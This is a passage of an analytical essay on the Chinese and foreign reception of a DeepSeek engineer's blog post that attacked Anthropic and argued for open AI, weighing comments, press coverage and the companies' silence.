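Disagreement is harder to find. According to DoNews, one reader asked Liu which prompt he had used to generate the essay, and Liu answered that he had written it by hand. The reader was joking about Liu's prose, or about how common AI-generated writing has become, and did not address his argument.

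Other readers focused on the aside in which Liu broke off his description of communism, saying he was afraid it wouldn't pass review. They took it as evidence of how strict Chinese censorship is. Liu replied in the note that he had stopped because he lacked the knowledge and experience to judge communism. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his original words, or with the asterisks he put in "Hitler" and "atomic bomb". But he also masked the middle of Anthropic's name once and then spelled it out in full a few lines later, so some of the masking was evidently playful. The aside is missing from the copy of the essay that Long reprints, and it isn't clear who removed it or why.

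These comments don't represent Chinese opinion, or even the opinion of Liu's readers. People who follow an engineer's blog tend to like him already. The owner of a WeChat account can choose which comments other people see, and the sites delete posts that break the state's rules. People who feel strongly also comment more. Suppose 100,000 people read the essay and half agree with it, and that 1 in 100 of those who agree comments, compared with 1 in 500 of those who disagree. The essay would get 500 favourable comments and 100 unfavourable ones, so 83 per cent of the comments would support Liu although only half of his readers agreed with him.

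### The Chinese press

Chinese journalists most liked the passage about knitting. Liu asks readers to imagine that they knit sweaters so well that rich people come from all the surrounding villages to order them, and that they enjoy knitting all afternoon by the window with a pot of tea, looking out at the hills and the cattle. Then somebody invents a machine that makes equally good sweaters much faster, and they have to use it because everyone else will. With twenty years' experience, they may still do better than other people with the same machine, but they can no longer spend their afternoons quietly knitting by the window.

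Zheng, DoNews, Guancha and iFeng retell this story, as does Long, who changes the sweaters to socks. The story explains an obscure job to people who have never heard of a kernel. Zheng extends the point to design, copywriting and data analysis, where people increasingly review what a machine has made. An editor could also tell the story without printing the comparison, which Liu himself had partly masked with asterisks.

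iFeng's technology desk put this reading most firmly. It told readers that this was not a story about unemployment, but about a craftsman watching a system he had helped to speed up catch up with his craft. It dug through his older posts too, and found him grumbling that he would have to get up at five or six to reach a comics convention by mid-morning, because he needed two hours for make-up and another hour and a half to travel. Details like these made him likeable, which probably did more for the essay's reception than any argument about open weights.

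Siyue contrasted Liu with founders who boast of overturning everything and with people who predict doom. iFeng's technology desk thought he held a sincere middle ground in the AI debate that others could learn from. That description fits what he wrote about kernels, but it hardly fits his remark about Anthropic.

Long wrote that readers had over-interpreted the essay as a statement about geopolitics, competition between companies and fear for jobs. Long then printed the whole text, including the remark, so that anyone who doubted this could check.

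Zhang says Huxiu, the technology site 36Kr and the state-owned business outlet Yicai covered Liu sympathetically. The link for 36Kr leads to an unrelated academic paper, so that example is hard to check. Huxiu was clearly sympathetic. It reprinted the essay and the note on 16 September, and its editors adopted Liu's view that the public had missed the point in their summary of the note. It also added its usual notice that the opinions were the author's alone. An outlet can sympathise with a young man giving up work he loves without agreeing with him about Hitler, and Yicai's coverage isn't a government position just because the state owns the outlet.

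Guancha took more interest in the quarrel with Anthropic. It asked in its headline whether the essay was a counterattack on the company, and opened with an unnamed commenter who said that Chinese models led by DeepSeek had begun to hit back, and had sent an engineer instead of the public relations department. A second commenter admired a man who sat up at two in the morning thinking about how to pass on the flame, though WeChat's timestamp on the essay is 00:26. Guancha then wrote that the essay's main subject was the dilemma of a top developer whose code hastens his own replacement, which suggests that it did not see the essay mainly as a counterattack.

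Guancha linked Anthropic's September report on DeepSeek and other Chinese labs to news that Nvidia and Palantir were limiting their use of Claude. It suggested that the industry was alarmed to see Anthropic analyse users' data and publicly name those involved. The details it took from The Information point to a narrower cause, Anthropic's practice of storing prompts and answers for 30 days, or up to two years if they trigger a safety warning. Palantir gave its customers a guide to insisting that AI developers keep none of their data, and refused to connect any model to its main software without an irrevocable promise to do the same. Nvidia restricted outside models to marginal work and used its own open models for chip design.

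Guancha thought this wariness of closed AI echoed Liu's warning. The two concerns overlap somewhat, because a company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to show anyone its secrets. But Liu thinks Anthropic will share too little of its AI, while the American companies were protecting their trade secrets and think Anthropic sees too much of their data. Guancha gives no sign that any of the companies had Liu or DeepSeek in mind.

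Zimubang's column, carried by DoNews, strayed furthest from what Liu wrote. Besides treating the essay as an attack on slowing down, Zimubang claimed that Liu and President Trump had "to some extent" reached a consensus that computing power is power. Liu asks whether power will matter more than technology or intelligence, but he doesn't mention chips. Zimubang also reported Liu as saying that he can't tell whether his ideals or his employer's business model drives him. That statement appears in neither the essay nor the note, and in the note Liu carefully separates what he enjoys from what he believes in.

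Liu's text contained enough material for stories about craft, but outlets that wrote about a fight with American AI had to add a good deal of their own.

### Observers abroad

*Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026), a story by the Spanish news agency EFE in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, did not lead with Hitler as some other foreign coverage did. It presents the essay as a warning that the most advanced AI could end up in the hands of American companies. Song observed that Liu had reversed Amodei's picture of China as something the democracies must hold in check by describing Anthropic as something the world needs protection from. Song also wrote that the Hitler comparison had added to the tension over AI safety before Xi Jinping and Trump were due to meet on 24 September, but named nobody in either government who had reacted to it.

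Zhang went much further than either. The article starts by calling it "obviously abhorrent" to liken anyone not guilty of crimes against humanity to Hitler, "let alone someone with a Jewish mother". Zhang is referring to Amodei, but Liu named only Anthropic, so the objection doesn't fit Liu's sentence exactly. Still, a reader looking for a person to put in Hitler's place will think of the chief executive first.

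Zhang condemns the comparison, then tries to explain why Liu made it and why so many people applauded. Zhang begins by arguing that many influential Americans sincerely believe democracies must lead in AI. Around San Francisco, this belief is rooted in effective altruism, a movement that uses reason to try to work out how to do the most good. In Washington, it comes from the hope that AI will secure America's place in the world.

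Chinese observers struggle to believe that anyone means this. According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls and tend to look for a coordinated plot against China, so they miss both the conviction and the infighting. Until recently, Chinese engineers and researchers thought they shared high hopes for technology and a practical attitude to business with their American counterparts. They are now finding out that some of those Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War, and their response, Zhang writes, is furious and increasingly radical. Zhang concludes that the Chinese people in closest contact with American AI are starting to think that "nothing more than anti-Chinese ideology" motivates it.

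Liu is the sort of person Zhang means. As a student he spent two months doing research at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. According to Zheng, he bought discounted food at the cheapest supermarket there and slept in the office for half a week to save on a hotel. Money was also the first of his reasons for turning down a doctorate. A Berkeley student would have a little over $3,000 a month after tax, and a room in a safe area would cost at least half of that. He called the pay an insult, but that is an economic grievance against American universities.

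The comments are weaker evidence. Most of the commenters are anonymous, and an essay at the top of Zhihu's hot list attracts all kinds of people, so nobody can say how many work in AI or have ever met an American researcher. The insults Zhang quotes are also accusations of scaremongering and something like fascism, which are not quite the same as accusing Anthropic of hating China.

Liu's own words only partly fit the argument. Neither the essay nor the note mentions American policy towards China. In the note he repeats his hope that the strongest AI will come first from DeepSeek "or other AI companies" that believe in openness. He does not limit this hope to Chinese companies, so an American company that published its best weights would qualify. It would be odd for him to write this if he had concluded that American AI is nothing but hostility to his country.

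One admission in the note does support Zhang's guess that Liu "probably" meant to rebuke Amodei. Liu writes that in the last part of the essay he had taken a passing kick at "A/", evidently Anthropic, which he had never much liked. So he chose his target on purpose, and his dislike predated Amodei's essay of 12 September. He doesn't say where it came from. Amodei's statements about China are a likely source, but so are Anthropic's closed models and its ban on Chinese customers, so a stronger claim than Zhang's would be hard to justify.

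Zhang also recounts a conversation in Seoul that summer at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Zhang told a Chinese attendee, who had worked around the field for years, about Amodei's case for keeping democracies ahead in AI. The man was baffled and asked whether it was really that straightforward or whether there was more to it. He sounds more puzzled than radical. The story illustrates the gap in understanding well, but it is only one conversation, with somebody Zhang describes as not a technical expert.

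Together, these responses are decent evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of many people who discuss AI on Chinese sites, but much weaker evidence that Chinese engineers have given up on American AI in general. The difference matters because any agreement to slow down AI development would need people on both sides who can check each other's technical claims. An engineer who can't stand Anthropic might still work with a university, a government testing centre or one of Anthropic's competitors.

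### DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Zhang, by 18 September DeepSeek had neither publicly defended Liu nor asked him to take the essay down. The second claim is harder to verify, because an employer can make such a request in private. Outsiders could see only that the essay was still on his blog. Huxiu's reprints carry a notice that Liu had authorised them, so he was still willing to have the essay republished two days after posting it, despite the controversy.

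Some readers took the essay as DeepSeek's answer despite Liu's disclaimer, including the Xiaohongshu users who called it a counterattack and the Guancha commenter who joked about the public relations department. DeepSeek is not known to have published anything that contradicts the disclaimer.

The coverage of the essay mentions no reply from Anthropic, OpenAI or Amodei, but nearly all of it dates from the week after Liu posted, so a reply may have come later. The lack of a reply also doesn't show what any of the companies thought, since large companies seldom respond to one sentence on an engineer's personal blog, whether the engineer works for them or for a competitor.
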